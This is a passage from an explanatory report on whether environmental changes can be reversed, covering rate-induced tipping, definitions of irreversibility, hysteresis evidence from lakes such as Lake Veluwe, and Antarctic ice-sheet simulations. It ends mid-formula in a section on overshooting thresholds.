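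Even a species with no living members may not be an entirely clear case of irreversibility. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) point out in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* that proponents of "de-extinction" claim they can overcome extinction, so what counts as irreversible depends partly on technology and on what people want. If de-extinction ever works, it will be because some genetic material survived, and we would still have to decide whether the new animals restored the old state or merely resembled it. The same question applies, in a milder form, to zoo animals, since a herd bred from a few founders has lost some genetic variety and may have lost learned behaviour such as migration routes.

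### Tipping because of speed

A driver can also tip a system without passing any threshold value. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call this *rate-induced tipping*. The driver changes so fast that the system's state cannot keep up with its moving equilibrium, although a slower change to the same final value would not have tipped it. In the picture of the ball and the valleys, the valley slides sideways without getting any shallower. The ball moves with the valley if it slides slowly enough, but is otherwise left behind on the far side of the hill.

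Their simplest example is

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

where λ is the driver and μ is a fixed positive number. At any fixed λ there is a stable equilibrium at x = −λ − √μ and an unstable one, the dividing line, at x = −λ + √μ. Raising λ moves both down by the same amount. They stay 2√μ apart and never meet, so there is no fold at any value of λ.

However, x can never fall faster than μ, because a square is never negative. If λ rises at a steady rate r below μ, a system that starts in its stable state trails the equilibrium by a constant distance. If r is greater than μ, the system keeps falling behind until the dividing line overtakes it, and then x runs away upwards. With μ = 1 and r = 2, the dividing line overtakes the system once λ has risen by about 3.14. With μ = 1 and r = 0.9, λ can rise indefinitely without this happening.

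Ashwin and colleagues found the same behaviour in a one-equation model of the planet's temperature. In each run, they changed the numbers that set how much sunlight the planet reflects from the same starting values to the same final values, varying only the speed. The temperature moved away from its equilibrium and came back when the speed parameter was 0.18 per year, but never came back when it was 0.19.

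The speed of change explains how a system leaves its old state but not whether it can return, so the five tests still apply. Another of their examples has only one stable state, and in some versions the system reaches it from any starting point if the driver is held constant. A fast enough change in the driver still throws the system far from that state, but the system must return once the driver stops changing, so the tipping is followed only by a lag. If there is a second stable state, an equally fast change could leave the system stuck there.

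Rate-induced tipping makes it easy to infer a threshold that doesn't exist. Suppose a system collapses when a rapidly rising driver reaches 5, and is still collapsed after the driver has gone back to 4. This doesn't establish 5 as a threshold, because the system might have survived a slower rise past 5. Researchers can also miss a real threshold, since Ashwin and colleagues note that a driver changing fast enough can sometimes pass through one without tipping the system.

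### Irreversible on what terms

Buhr and colleagues examined 91 scientific articles in which "irreversible" or "reversible" played an important part, and about three quarters of the articles never defined the word. The definitions they did find conflict. Some writers call a system "irreversible" if it needs a larger change in the driver to recover, which is hysteresis. One group of these writers reserves "permanently irreversible" for a change that cannot be reversed at all. Others mean that recovery takes longer than people can wait, which may be only a lag.

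The IPCC belongs with the last group. Its current glossary calls a state irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes "substantially longer than the time scale of interest". The definition in its previous assessment, which Buhr and colleagues print beside the new one, compared the recovery time with the time the damage took. The two definitions can classify the same change differently. If damage takes 10 years and recovery takes 60, the change is irreversible under the old definition but reversible under the new one for anyone planning a century ahead. If damage and recovery each take 1,000 years, the change is reversible under the old definition but irreversible under the new one for the same planner.

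The new definition is better for making decisions because it requires people to name the period they care about. For example, the glossary calls marine ice sheet instability, a kind of self-sustaining glacier retreat, irreversible on a timescale of decades to centuries. The choice of period is not purely scientific. Buhr and colleagues describe influential work on climate tipping points that uses a "political" horizon of less than 100 years and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A change that takes 500 years to reverse is irreversible on the political horizon but reversible on the ethical one.

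But a timescale alone doesn't distinguish a slow system from one stuck in a second stable state. To someone planning for the next century, a system that takes 5,000 years to recover is as irreversible as a stuck one, though only the slow system will recover unaided if the driver returns to its old value. The IPCC's definition also counts only recovery through natural processes, which excludes interventions such as releasing oryx or catching bream. That is reasonable for a panel studying what the climate will do by itself, but the available interventions matter most to anyone deciding whether to attempt a repair.

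Cost matters for the same reason. Buhr and colleagues quote ecologists who observe that reversibility often depends on money and public support. Suppose the farmers around the lake with b = 0.52 can afford to halve its phosphorus input from the level at which it collapsed, but not to make the 73% cut that recovery needs. Halving the input alone would leave the water permanently murky, but also removing about 45% of the phosphorus from the water once would clear it, if someone paid for the removal.

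Whether a system appears to have recovered also depends on what people measure. In the Antarctic simulations, Mathiot and colleagues followed several ice streams (fast-flowing rivers of ice within the ice sheet) for centuries after the atmosphere had returned to normal. In most of the streams that kept losing ice, the flow of ice into the sea suggested a recovery because it returned to its usual rate within 500 years, but the amount of ice on land kept falling further below that in the undisturbed run.

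## What lakes show about recovery

The stoneworts of Lake Veluwe disappeared in the late 1960s, when the water held more than 0.20 milligrams of phosphorus per litre, and returned only after the concentration fell below 0.10. Hysteresis would produce a gap like that, but so would a slow recovery or a second pollutant that nobody had dealt with. Lake Veluwe and the other lakes cited as examples of hysteresis therefore need the same tests as the Arctic ice.

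### Lake Veluwe under the tests

Nitrogen also feeds algae, and Ibelings and colleagues think it may have contributed to the delay, though they say they cannot confirm this. Their earliest measurement, from 1977, was more than 6 milligrams per litre. A survey of shallow Danish lakes had found abundant plants only below 2 milligrams per litre. Lake Veluwe was still above that level in most of the years when its stoneworts were returning, and they spread fastest in 1996 and 1997, when nitrogen was down to about 1.2.

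Phosphorus also kept falling, from above 0.10 in the murky years to between 0.06 and 0.10 while the lake was partly clear, and between 0.04 and 0.06 once it was clear throughout. Nobody held phosphorus at one level to see whether the lake would clear with time alone. Some of the 17-year delay was probably lag, because stoneworts spread from a stock of spores and fragments in the lake bed that takes years to build up.

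The weather may have helped. *Planktothrix*, the main cyanobacterium of the murky years, grows well in dim light and makes the water even dimmer. It lost its dominance in the mid-1980s during a run of cold winters, when long ice cover may have left too few filaments to start a large summer bloom.

The better evidence for two stable states comes from comparing different parts of the lake. For several years in the early 1990s, the water was clear above the stonewort beds and murky elsewhere, with a sharp boundary, and the clear patches recovered quickly after a storm. This is close to comparing two copies of the same lake, one in each state, except that the beds were in the shallowest water, where more light reaches the bottom anyway.

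Bream and stoneworts seem to have affected different kinds of cloudiness. In a statistical analysis that Ibelings and colleagues cite, stonewort cover was the main factor in cloudiness from algae, while cloudiness from other matter, chiefly mud, was mainly associated with the amount of bream. Fishing cut the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. Ibelings and colleagues think the stoneworts would probably have had trouble reaching the deepest parts of the lake without this reduction.

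Zebra mussels would probably not have come back either. They filter algae out of the water, but they need a firm surface to live on, and bream disturb them and bury them in silt. Once established, they pack what they filter into pellets that sink quickly, which keeps the water clear and improves their own habitat. They passed 200 per square metre only in 1996, when stoneworts already covered more than 30% of the lake, so they seem to have strengthened the clear state rather than started it. In several North American lakes, invading mussels cleared the water first and plants followed.

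The fishing, the fall in nitrogen and the further fall in phosphorus all happened within a few years, so researchers cannot determine the cause from the field data. Future data from the lake may be more informative. Ibelings and colleagues expect wetter weather to wash more phosphorus off the surrounding farmland, and they cite an estimate that the clear state should survive 0.10 to 0.15 milligrams of phosphorus per litre if managers look after the plants, mussels and fish. If it does, the lake will be clear at concentrations where it used to be murky.

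### Stores that run out and loops that don't

Murky lakes elsewhere have problems similar to Lake Veluwe's, though usually with more old phosphorus leaking from the mud. *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* describes a review of 35 cases in which people had reduced the phosphorus input. Most of the lakes reached a new steady state within 10 to 15 years, and phosphorus from the mud appeared to be the main reason for the delay. This delay is a lag, because the phosphorus stored in the mud runs down over time.

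Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, explains that large water fleas, which graze on algae, hide from fish among rooted underwater plants during the day. When the plants are lost, fish eat most of the water fleas and the algae multiply. Bottom-feeding fish also take over. They release more nutrients from the mud and, together with the waves, disturb the bed so often that new plants struggle to take root.

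A loop like this could in principle keep a lake in the murky state indefinitely, because bream breed and each generation can keep the water murky for the next. A store of old phosphorus, by contrast, eventually runs out, so it only delays recovery. Even so, Scheffer expects two stable states only in shallow lakes with intermediate nutrient levels.

Recovering lakes can also pass through conditions that fit neither state well. The Freshwater Blog's *Macrophyte recovery in eutrophic shallow lakes requires both internal and external restoration* (2018) describes data that Sabine Hilt and colleagues collected from 21 lakes. After nutrient cuts, many of the lakes had clear water in spring, which let plants return, but cyanobacteria still bloomed in summer. An adapted version of PCLake, a detailed computer model of shallow lakes, reproduced this intermediate condition and gave separate nutrient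 thresholds for entering and leaving it. A lake with spring plants and summer blooms might therefore be recovering slowly, or it might stay in that condition until nutrients fall further.

### Phosphorus in the fields

A lake may also stay murky because the pollution never fully stopped. Carpenter (2005), in *Eutrophication of aquatic ecosystems*, used a model of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin to study phosphorus stored in farm soils. Farming has added far more phosphorus to soils than rock weathering would have. Rain carries a little of it into the lake every year, and lakes need very little to turn green. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's press release on the study was titled *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*.

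A store like this could mislead people. If the excess phosphorus in the soil had a response time of 300 years, about 90% of it would still be there 30 years after farmers stopped adding to it. The lake would seem not to have responded, even though the farmers had done what was asked of them.

This could be called a lag or a driver that nobody has restored, depending on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system is only the lake, the driver is the phosphorus flowing in, which is still too high. If the system includes the fields, the driver is the fertiliser, and the lake and its soils are responding very slowly. Carpenter calls this type of pollution "not reversible unless there are substantial changes in soil management". In this report's terms, recovery on any time scale people care about needs another intervention. The release mentions reducing erosion and developing ways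 to take phosphorus out of the soil.

Soil phosphorus can explain why a lake stays murky without any hysteresis, but the two can also act together. In the lake with b = 0.52, a leak of 0.03 from the fields would be only about 40% of the input that caused the collapse, but it is above the recovery threshold and would keep the lake murky for as long as it lasted. Without hysteresis, the same leak would do much less harm. Finding out which explanation applies requires measuring the phosphorus that reaches the lake, because the amount farmers have stopped spreading is a poor guide to it.

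Managers reduced the phosphorus entering Lake Veluwe, so soils can't explain why the water stayed murky after its phosphorus level had dropped. Soils may have helped keep the remaining input from falling further.

### Taking out the fish

*Biomanipulation* means changing a lake's animals to clear its water. Usually people remove fish that eat water fleas or dig in the mud, or add predatory fish that eat those fish. If it works, the water fleas multiply and eat the algae, more light reaches the bottom, and plants grow back. Biomanipulation is also a useful test for a second stable state, because it changes the lake's state without changing the driver, which is usually nutrient input. A temporary change of this kind should have a permanent effect only if a second stable state exists.

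Scheffer writes that temporarily reducing the fish stock can often switch a lake to a stable clear state. The success rate is hard to state as a percentage because it depends on how long after the fish removal the lake is assessed. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) use long monitoring records and sediment cores to show that the benefits fade where nutrients have not also fallen. These lakes typically return to murky water gradually, over 5 to 10 years.

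In *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023), Daniel Graeber, who co-wrote the study, concludes that adding predatory fish cannot stabilise a shallow lake in the long term because there is no alternative stable state. The relapses do not establish this, because removing fish should also fail in a lake with two thresholds if its nutrients are above the collapse threshold. A slow relapse is also consistent with a threshold, because the forces pushing a lake towards murky water are weak just above the collapse threshold, and the lake could stay fairly clear for years.

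The relapses do show that removing fish cannot replace cutting nutrients. A fairer test of bistability would be to remove fish from lakes at intermediate nutrient levels, hold the nutrients steady, and check whether the water is still clear after 20 years. Lake Veluwe doesn't provide such a test, because phosphorus kept falling while the boats were removing the bream.

### Looking for two clusters

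If shallow lakes have two stable states, a large sample should contain two groups at the same nutrient level, one with few algae and one with many. Davidson and colleagues looked for these groups in 902 lakes with a mean depth of less than 3 metres, 780 in Denmark and 122 in the north-eastern United States. They had 2,986 summer averages of phosphorus, nitrogen and chlorophyll-a, the green pigment used to estimate the amount of algae.

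A long winter or a good year for young fish can change a lake's algae without any change in nutrients, so data from a single summer are noisy. This noise could easily hide two groups or make one group look like two. Davidson and colleagues therefore averaged each lake's data over two to five years. If there were two groups, averaging should make the gap between them clearer, but a single line relating algae to nutrients should fit no better. If there was only one group, the line should fit better as more years are averaged.

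They first checked this on simulated lakes. In the version with two states, the data came in equal thirds from lakes in one state, lakes in the other, and lakes that switched. The tests distinguished this version from one with a single state. The real lakes looked like the single-state version. Neither the algae readings nor their distances from the fitted line formed two clusters, and the fit improved when the averages covered longer periods.

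| Years averaged | Lakes with enough data | Variation in algae explained by phosphorus, single years | Same lakes, averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 203 | 64% | 72% |
| 3 | 142 | 68% | 78% |
| 4 | 124 | 63% | 75% |
| 5 | 99 | 70% | 83% |

This is the best evidence against the theory, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that most shallow lakes are bistable. But only 99 of the 902 lakes had five-year averages. Theory also predicts two states only at intermediate nutrient levels, and when Davidson and colleagues restricted the analysis to a middle range, the number of lakes with five-year averages fell to 27. The pattern was largely the same, but the nitrogen models for those lakes explained very little of the variation.

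The simulated states were also far apart. At 1 milligram of nitrogen per litre, chlorophyll averaged 40 micrograms per litre in one state and 170 in the other. The tests can evidently detect a gap of that size if it exists in many lakes and at all nutrient levels. In another simulation, lakes entered an unstable second state only occasionally, and the results looked most like those with no second state.

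A more basic problem is that algae are only one cause of murky water. In Lake Veluwe, mud kept the water murky after 1979, and a chart of algae against phosphorus would show little of that. The chart would also not show the kind of hysteresis in the lake equation, where the two states differ in how much phosphorus is in the water. With b = 0.52 and an input of 0.05, the murky lake holds about ten times as much phosphorus as the clear one. If algae are proportional to phosphorus, both lakes lie on the same straight line, and the chart doesn't show that they receive the same input. Two clusters might still appear along the line if all lakes had similar thresholds, but differences between lakes would blur them.

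So the study is mainly relevant to one version of the theory, in which plants keep algae scarce for many years even though there is enough phosphorus to support a lot of them. Ibelings and colleagues did find significantly less algae per unit of phosphorus in the years when Lake Veluwe had stoneworts, but that evidence comes from a single lake.

Davidson and colleagues accept that plants and algae each promote their own success, but doubt that these feedbacks are strong enough to resist a change in nutrients for long. They argue that most of what has been called hysteresis is a lag in the lake's response. Past conditions can still affect a lake through long-lived fish, buried seeds and altered mud. They cite studies in which fish and plants took 10 to 15 years to respond.

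At a conference in 2023, Davidson and Sayer presented sediment records from three shallow lakes that had changed gradually for decades before losing their underwater plants. Such gradual change is compatible with a threshold. Scheffer himself describes taller plants replacing small ones, and algae slowly thickening, before shade kills the vegetation. But Davidson and Sayer also report no clear jump at the end, which is harder to reconcile with a threshold.

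A published reply is hard to find, but other lake scientists have been preparing one. Langenhaun (2024) archived data for a manuscript, *Dispelling doubts about an influential theory*, whose full title adds that alternative equilibria are common in shallow lakes. The files include data from German lakes and a script for running the lake model PCLake. Langenhaun (2025), in *Global lake morphometries and nutrient loads suggest widespread occurrence of alternative equilibria*, archived a larger set of simulations. These model lakes of various sizes and depths, starting each from both a clear and a murky state with the same phosphorus input, and compare the two after 30 years.

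Starting from both states is the right design, and using phosphorus input as the driver avoids the problem with the water measurements. But this can show only that lakes would be bistable if PCLake describes them correctly. *Regime shifts in shallow lakes explained by critical turbidity* (2023) supports the theory with a simpler model, but it uses PCLake both to set that model's parameters and to test the model, so the two are not independent evidence.

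### Deep lakes

Plants can cover the whole bed of a shallow lake but only the edges of a deep one, so the feedback between plants and clear water should matter less in deep lakes. In *Seeking alternative stable states in a deep lake*, Bruel, Marchetto, Bernard and colleagues (2018) suspected that earlier researchers had found no thresholds in deep lakes because the lakes had crossed them long before anyone studied them. They used remains in the sediment of Lake Varese, in northern Italy, to reconstruct about a century of its history.

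They were partly right. Life near the shore of Lake Varese changed abruptly at a low phosphorus level, after flickering between conditions. Soon afterwards phosphorus rose steeply, and the open-water community changed abruptly too. That community has recovered little, but Bruel and colleagues found no evidence of hysteresis. They attribute its present course to a warming climate. The lake therefore fails the first test, because the climate has warmed while phosphorus has fallen.

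Lake Constance, on the borders of Germany, Austria and Switzerland, is up to 251 metres deep and had a cleaner recovery. Its phosphorus rose from under 10 micrograms per litre in the early 1950s to 87 at the end of the 1970s. Sewage treatment plants and a ban on phosphates in detergents then brought it back to 10 or less in the 2000s. In *Clockwise hysteresis of diatoms in response to nutrient dynamics during eutrophication*, Milan, Albrecht and colleagues (2022) tracked the lake's diatoms, algae whose glassy shells last for centuries in mud. They dated the layers of a sediment core using traces of known floods and counted 400 shell halves in each sample.

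The diatom community changed quickly as phosphorus rose and recovered quickly as it fell. When Milan and colleagues plotted the community against phosphorus, the paths of change and recovery still formed a loop, but it ran in the opposite direction from the one two stable states would produce. The diatoms began to recover while the phosphorus reading was still too high for that explanation.

The reason is how phosphorus is measured. The standard reading for a deep lake is the average over the whole water column in late winter, when the layers mix. But diatoms grow near the surface in the warmer months, and sewage enters there too. The surface held more phosphorus than the winter average suggested while pollution was rising, and less once the sewage plants were running. At mid-range winter readings the difference was almost 6 micrograms per litre, so at the same reading, diatoms had more phosphorus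 while pollution was rising than while it was falling.

Milan and colleagues call this "clockwise hysteresis" and propose it as a fourth class of lake, alongside Carpenter's reversible, hysteretic and irreversible classes. It can occur in a lake with only one stable state if the driver is measured in the wrong place, so it is not hysteresis in the sense used here. A loop on a graph can therefore suggest a second stable state where there is none, even when the driver has returned to its old value. The direction of the loop is a useful check, because a second stable state delays recovery and cannot make it happen sooner.

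### How common is proven hysteresis?

*Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* lists the criteria for saying that a lake has passed a tipping point of this kind. The lake must change abruptly, through positive feedback, in response to a gradual change in the driver. Its readings must form two clusters, and it must follow a different path when the driver is reversed. The record for Lake Sanabria in Spain, the subject of the paper, is still too short to test the last criterion accurately. Most lakes have the same problem, because monitoring usually starts after the damage.

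Davidson and colleagues cite a review of 135 reported regime shifts (large, lasting changes of state) in fresh water, very few of which met the criteria for a true regime shift. Gilarranz, Narwani and colleagues (2022) examined 1,015 lakes around the world in *Regime shifts, trends, and variability of lake productivity at a global scale* and found that few had undergone a regime shift, though the number was rising over time. *Abrupt changes in algal biomass of thousands of US lakes* covers 24,452 lakes over 34 years. Only 13% had the potential for a regime shift, while 71% had abrupt but temporary changes in algae.

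These figures do not estimate how many lakes have hysteresis. A lake can have two stable states but never be disturbed enough to shift to the second, and a lake that does shift may return along the same path, without hysteresis. Still, temporary changes are much more common, and we would expect them after a bad year in a lake with a single stable state.

*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a recent review, still calls shallow lakes the canonical system for this type of tipping. That is mainly because their feedbacks are well understood and models of them behave as the theory predicts. Proof from real lakes is rare. Even in Lake Veluwe, one of the best-documented candidates, the effects of a lag, a fall in nitrogen and the removal of the bream are hard to separate. Delays of 10 to 15 years after a nutrient cut are much better established, so a lake that is still murky after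 five years is more likely to be recovering slowly than to be stuck in that state.

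## What ice sheets show about recovery

In Lake Veluwe, too much changed at once for researchers to tell what cleared the water. Nobody has watched a real ice sheet collapse and grow back, but in a simulation, a modeller can change only the temperature, hold it steady for 50,000 years, and start one run with a full ice sheet and another with bare rock.

The state of an ice sheet is the amount of ice it holds, which researchers express as how far sea level would rise if that ice were lost. Antarctica holds enough to raise sea level by 58 metres, and Greenland by about 7. The driver is usually the global average temperature, given below in degrees above its pre-industrial level.

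### How ice loss keeps itself going

Most of the ice in West Antarctica and some of the ice in East Antarctica rests on rock below sea level. Ice flows outwards from the interior until it is thin enough to lift off the bed and float, forming an ice shelf. The line where it starts to float is the *grounding line*. Where a shelf presses against islands or the sides of a bay, it slows the ice behind it.

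*Marine ice-sheet instability* usually begins when warmer water melts the ice shelf from below. The thinner shelf holds back less ice, so the ice behind it speeds up, thins and lifts off the bed, which moves the grounding line inland. If the bed gets deeper inland, the ice at the new grounding line is thicker, so it flows out much faster, thins again and the line moves further inland. The retreat can continue without more warming until the line reaches a place where the bed rises inland. A strong enough ice shelf can also hold the line in place on a bed that deepens inland.

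This feedback is weak while the grounding line sits on a ridge, strong on the slope behind the ridge, and weak again at the next ridge. The feedback in the lake equation had to follow the same pattern to produce two stable states.

Melting also lowers the surface of the ice into warmer air. In the Antarctic models discussed here, air temperature rises by about 6.5 to 8 °C per kilometre of descent, so ice that has lost 500 metres of height is in air 3 to 4 °C warmer and melts faster, even if the climate has stayed the same. This *melt–elevation feedback* has little effect in Antarctica today because the surface hardly melts. It also makes regrowth difficult, because once the ice has gone, new snow has to survive the summer on rock far below the old surface, where the air is warmer.

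Melting also darkens the surface. Snow gives way to bare ice and pools of water, and eventually to rock or open sea, all of which absorb more sunlight. Sellevold and Vizcaíno (2020), in *Global Warming Threshold and Mechanisms for Accelerated Greenland Ice Sheet Surface Mass*, simulated Greenland while carbon dioxide rose to four times its pre-industrial level. At about 2.7 °C of global warming, the zone that loses ice in summer began to spread faster, and six years later Greenland's surface was losing more ice than it gained from snow. The extra energy for melting had come mainly from infrared radiation until then, but afterwards the spreading melt zone made the surface much darker.

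Other effects slow the loss. Warmer air brings more snow to Antarctica, and the bed rises as the ice on it gets lighter, which makes the water at the grounding line shallower. In *Highlighting processes underlying the stability and hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet*, a preprint from February 2026, Swierczek-Jereczek, Alvarez-Solas and colleagues held the bed fixed in one simulation to test how much its rise matters. With the bed fixed, the main collapse of the Wilkes basin in East Antarctica started at 5.5 °C instead of 5.9 °C and raised sea level by 13 metres instead of 6. Over the long run, the bed also makes the ice less stable. Ice sheets are thickest inland, so their weight presses the bed down furthest there and steepens the slope that allows runaway retreat of the grounding line.

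### One degree in ten thousand years

In *The hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet* (2020), Garbe, Albrecht and colleagues simulated the whole loop. In this very slow simulation, which Garbe described on the European Geosciences Union's blog, they started with an ice sheet close to the pre-industrial one, warmed it until the ice had gone, and then cooled the bare continent at the same rate. The ice could not keep up even at that rate, so they also held the temperature at every full degree, and at every half degree between 6 and 9 °C during warming, until the volume of ice stopped changing.

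Below 1 °C of warming, the Antarctic ice sheet grew slightly because of extra snow. Around 2 °C, the grounding lines in West Antarctica retreated a long way, and the ice sheet lost enough ice to raise sea level by more than 2 metres. Between 6 and 9 °C, it lost more than 70% of its ice, equivalent to over 40 metres of sea level, mainly through the melt–elevation feedback in East Antarctica. Above 10 °C, almost no ice was left.

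The ice sheet was smaller at most temperatures during cooling than it had been during warming. The gap was widest around 6 °C, at more than 35 metres in the continuous run and more than 20 metres in the runs that paused. Roughly 15 metres of the wider gap was therefore lag, even though the temperature changed by only one degree every 10,000 years. The other 20 metres are good evidence that the model has two stable states, because both the warming and cooling ice sheets had settled in the paused runs.

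How far the temperature must fall for recovery depends on whether one measures the ice sheet's volume or the location of its ice. In the paused runs, a return to the pre-industrial temperature brought back nearly all of the original volume, but the ice lay in different places. The West Antarctic grounding lines returned to their present positions only when the world was at least 1 °C colder than before industrialisation. Garbe and colleagues suggest that today's ice sheet may be a legacy of the last ice age, when temperatures were 3 to 4 °C lower. If they are right, the pre-industrial climate was cold enough to preserve the existing West Antarctic ice but not to rebuild it.

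The West Antarctic threshold is the least certain of these figures, because it changes a lot with the model's resolution and settings. The results above about 8 °C hardly change with either. None of the figures is a forecast for a particular date, since the real climate is warming about 200 times faster than the simulated one.

### More thresholds and a wider loop

Garbe and colleagues set the temperature directly, so in their model the loss of ice could not warm the climate by exposing dark rock and water. Leloup, Quiquet and colleagues (2025), in *Hysteresis of the Antarctic ice sheet with a coupled climate-ice-sheet model*, set the carbon dioxide level instead and used a climate model to calculate the temperature, so changes in the ice could affect it. They started some runs with the pre-industrial ice sheet and others with bare rock, and compared the results at the same carbon dioxide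 level.

The darkening of the surface strengthened the hysteresis and produced thresholds at which nearly all the ice disappeared or returned. Leloup and colleagues warn that models without this feedback may overestimate how much carbon dioxide the ice sheet can withstand. The carbon dioxide thresholds also depended on the Earth's orbit, because less carbon dioxide is needed to melt the ice sheet when summer sunlight in the south is stronger.

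Both methods can miss smaller steps. According to Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues, studies that use about ten separate levels of the driver, as Leloup's did, can miss a collapse that happens between two of them. If the temperature rises continuously, it keeps rising during a collapse, so a sudden loss at one temperature looks like a steep but gradual loss over a range of temperatures. Their own simulation raised the temperature only while Antarctica was losing less than 40 billion tonnes of ice a year, about a quarter of the real rate between 2008 and 2018. When the loss was faster, the simulation held the temperature constant until the loss slowed.

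The simulated ice sheet collapsed in 12 steps, each raising sea level by more than half a metre. One was in West Antarctica, nine were in East Antarctic basins below sea level, and two were in the East Antarctic interior. Marine ice-sheet instability drove most of them, including those in the eastern basins, where earlier studies had mainly blamed surface melting. West Antarctica and the Wilkes basin contributed almost nothing to sea level before they collapsed, so measurements of ice loss would have given little warning.

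| Region | Warming at which it collapses | Warming at which it regrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| West Antarctica | Just under 2.3 °C | Below 0 °C |
| Wilkes basin | 5.9 °C | Below 1 °C |
| Aurora basin | 8.6 °C | 2.6 °C |

The basins do not simply recover in the reverse of the order in which they collapsed. The Wilkes basin fits that pattern, as the first of the eastern basins to lose its ice and the last to regain it, but the Aurora basin, the last major one to lose its ice, is also among the last to regain it. As the ice sheet regrows, it reaches most of the coast and then stays there through a long stretch of cooling, because the sea is still too warm for it to advance. Its ragged edge exposes a lot of ice to the water. Once the ice starts to fill a bay, the edge gets shorter and loses less ice, which helps it fill the rest.

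At the same temperature, the warming and cooling paths for the whole ice sheet differ by up to 35 metres of sea level, compared with 20 metres in Garbe's paused runs. The same volume of ice can correspond to temperatures up to 4.5 °C apart, compared with 2.5 °C in Garbe's runs. Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues think the differences are larger because their modelled ice is more sensitive to the ocean. Their model includes melting by seawater at the grounding line, which recent observations suggest happens, and a friction law, based on laboratory experiments, that lets fast-moving ice slide more easily.

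Nobody expects Antarctica to lose all its ice soon, so the preprint also reports simulations in which cooling begins at several intermediate stages of ice loss, rather than from bare rock. In most of them, the volume of ice barely changed until the temperature had fallen to the point at which a bare continent would have regained that much ice. When cooling from 2.3 °C of warming to the pre-industrial temperature began just after West Antarctica had collapsed, sea level even rose by another metre, because snowfall declined while the sea was still too warm for the ice to advance.

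Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues call the loss of West Antarctica irreversible in practice, because people are unlikely to cool the planet below its pre-industrial temperature. Under the five tests, the loss counts as hysteresis if such cooling is attainable and as irreversible by the driver alone if it isn't. They caution that their 16-kilometre grid is too coarse to give reliable thresholds and that their model leaves out surface darkening. A finer map of the bed shows extra islands that might make regrowth easier. The temperatures in the table could therefore change a good deal, although the evidence that Antarctica has more than two or three thresholds is stronger.

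### Which ice recovers from a short shock

The Antarctic simulations by Mathiot and colleagues, also reported in a preprint (April 2026), resemble a sudden accident more than a slow rise in temperature. In the simulations, 55 years of extreme heat increased melting under the ice shelves about thirteenfold. The ocean recovered within decades, but the ice responded differently from place to place.

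In the part of East Antarctica that includes the Wilkes and Aurora basins, the grounding lines slowly moved back towards their old positions and the ice began to regain mass. This doesn't contradict the other simulations, because the shock was probably too short for the Wilkes basin to reach its threshold. A plug of ice near the coast protects that basin. Removing the plug would require a loss of 30,000 billion tonnes of ice, and the basin lost only about 1,200 billion.

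But 14 ice streams, mostly elsewhere, kept losing ice. In seven of them, including Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica, the grounding line was still retreating at the end of the 500-year simulation. In the others, it eventually stopped or advanced again, usually after a couple of centuries. Retreat that stops by itself could just be a lag, so the seven still retreating are better candidates for a second stable state, though 500 years is too short to be sure even about them. Thwaites changed little in its first 100 years and then retreated quickly, so in a 100-year simulation it would have appeared to withstand the shock.

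A known fault in the model is that nearby Pine Island Glacier does not retreat at all, although other studies place it on the edge of irreversible retreat. The model probably melts too little ice at the glacier's grounding line. It also keeps the outer edges of the ice shelves fixed. If real shelves broke up, the ice loss could be harder to reverse than in the model.

### What past climates can add

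Evidence from the distant past is consistent with parts of the loop. Antarctica first froze over about 34 million years ago, when the world cooled by 4 to 5 °C from a climate about 6 to 8 °C warmer than the pre-industrial one, and it seems never to have been ice-free since. In Garbe's model, melting all the ice takes about 10 °C of warming. This difference fits hysteresis, in which an ice sheet forms at a lower temperature than it melts. But the comparison is imperfect because much more of the Antarctic bed probably lay above sea level then, which would have made it easier for ice to spread.

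The ice ages are more useful because temperatures rose and fell repeatedly while the bed beneath the ice was more like today's. Garbe and colleagues cite geological records and models that suggest West Antarctica can pass between full, intermediate and collapsed states within one to several thousand years. In simulations of these cycles described in PreventionWeb's *Antarctic ice sheet tipping points in the last 800,000 years*, West Antarctica collapses once the ocean is 0 to 0.25 °C warmer than today. Mathiot and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 1.2 °C for the Amundsen Sea, so the amount of warming needed is very uncertain.

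In simulations driven by past climate cycles, the ice sheet differed from its equilibrium size by more than 8 metres of sea-level equivalent during the warmer periods of roughly the past 400,000 years. The summary attributes this gap mainly to instability in the ice rather than to slow response. This may mean that the ice sheet would have lost West Antarctica at equilibrium, but the simulated ice sheet still had ice there when the climate cooled again.

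Nobody has observed a complete hysteresis loop in a real ice sheet, mainly because it takes too long. Warming by 10 °C and cooling again at Garbe's rate takes 200,000 years, while detailed measurements of Antarctica's mass cover about four decades. Geological records go back far enough, but temperatures rarely stayed steady long enough for the ice to stabilize, and sunlight and carbon dioxide changed too. To establish hysteresis, the records would have to show an ice sheet stable at two different sizes in the same climate, not just that ice disappeared and came back.

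Researchers have not settled whether the West Antarctic ice sheet has begun to collapse. Garbe and colleagues cite studies from 2014 suggesting that a collapse might already be under way around the Amundsen Sea. Mathiot and colleagues cite a 2023 study suggesting that the recent retreat may not yet be self-sustaining.

### Going past a threshold and coming back

A slow system can survive a temporary *overshoot*, in which the driver passes the collapse threshold and then returns. In the lake with b = 0.52, the clear state disappears when the input exceeds 0.0735 (the fold), but the water takes time to turn murky. If the input jumps from 0.05 to 0.08, phosphorus in the water rises from 0.126, and its rise slows sharply near 0.314, where the clear state last existed. If the input returns to 0.05 before the phosphorus reaches the dividing line at 0.579, the lake clears. Reaching that line takes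 almost 11 times the clear lake's response time at an input of 0.08, but less than 4 times at 0.10.

Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, give a general rule for drivers that rise and fall smoothly. A system survives if

P/D < 16(τ/t)²

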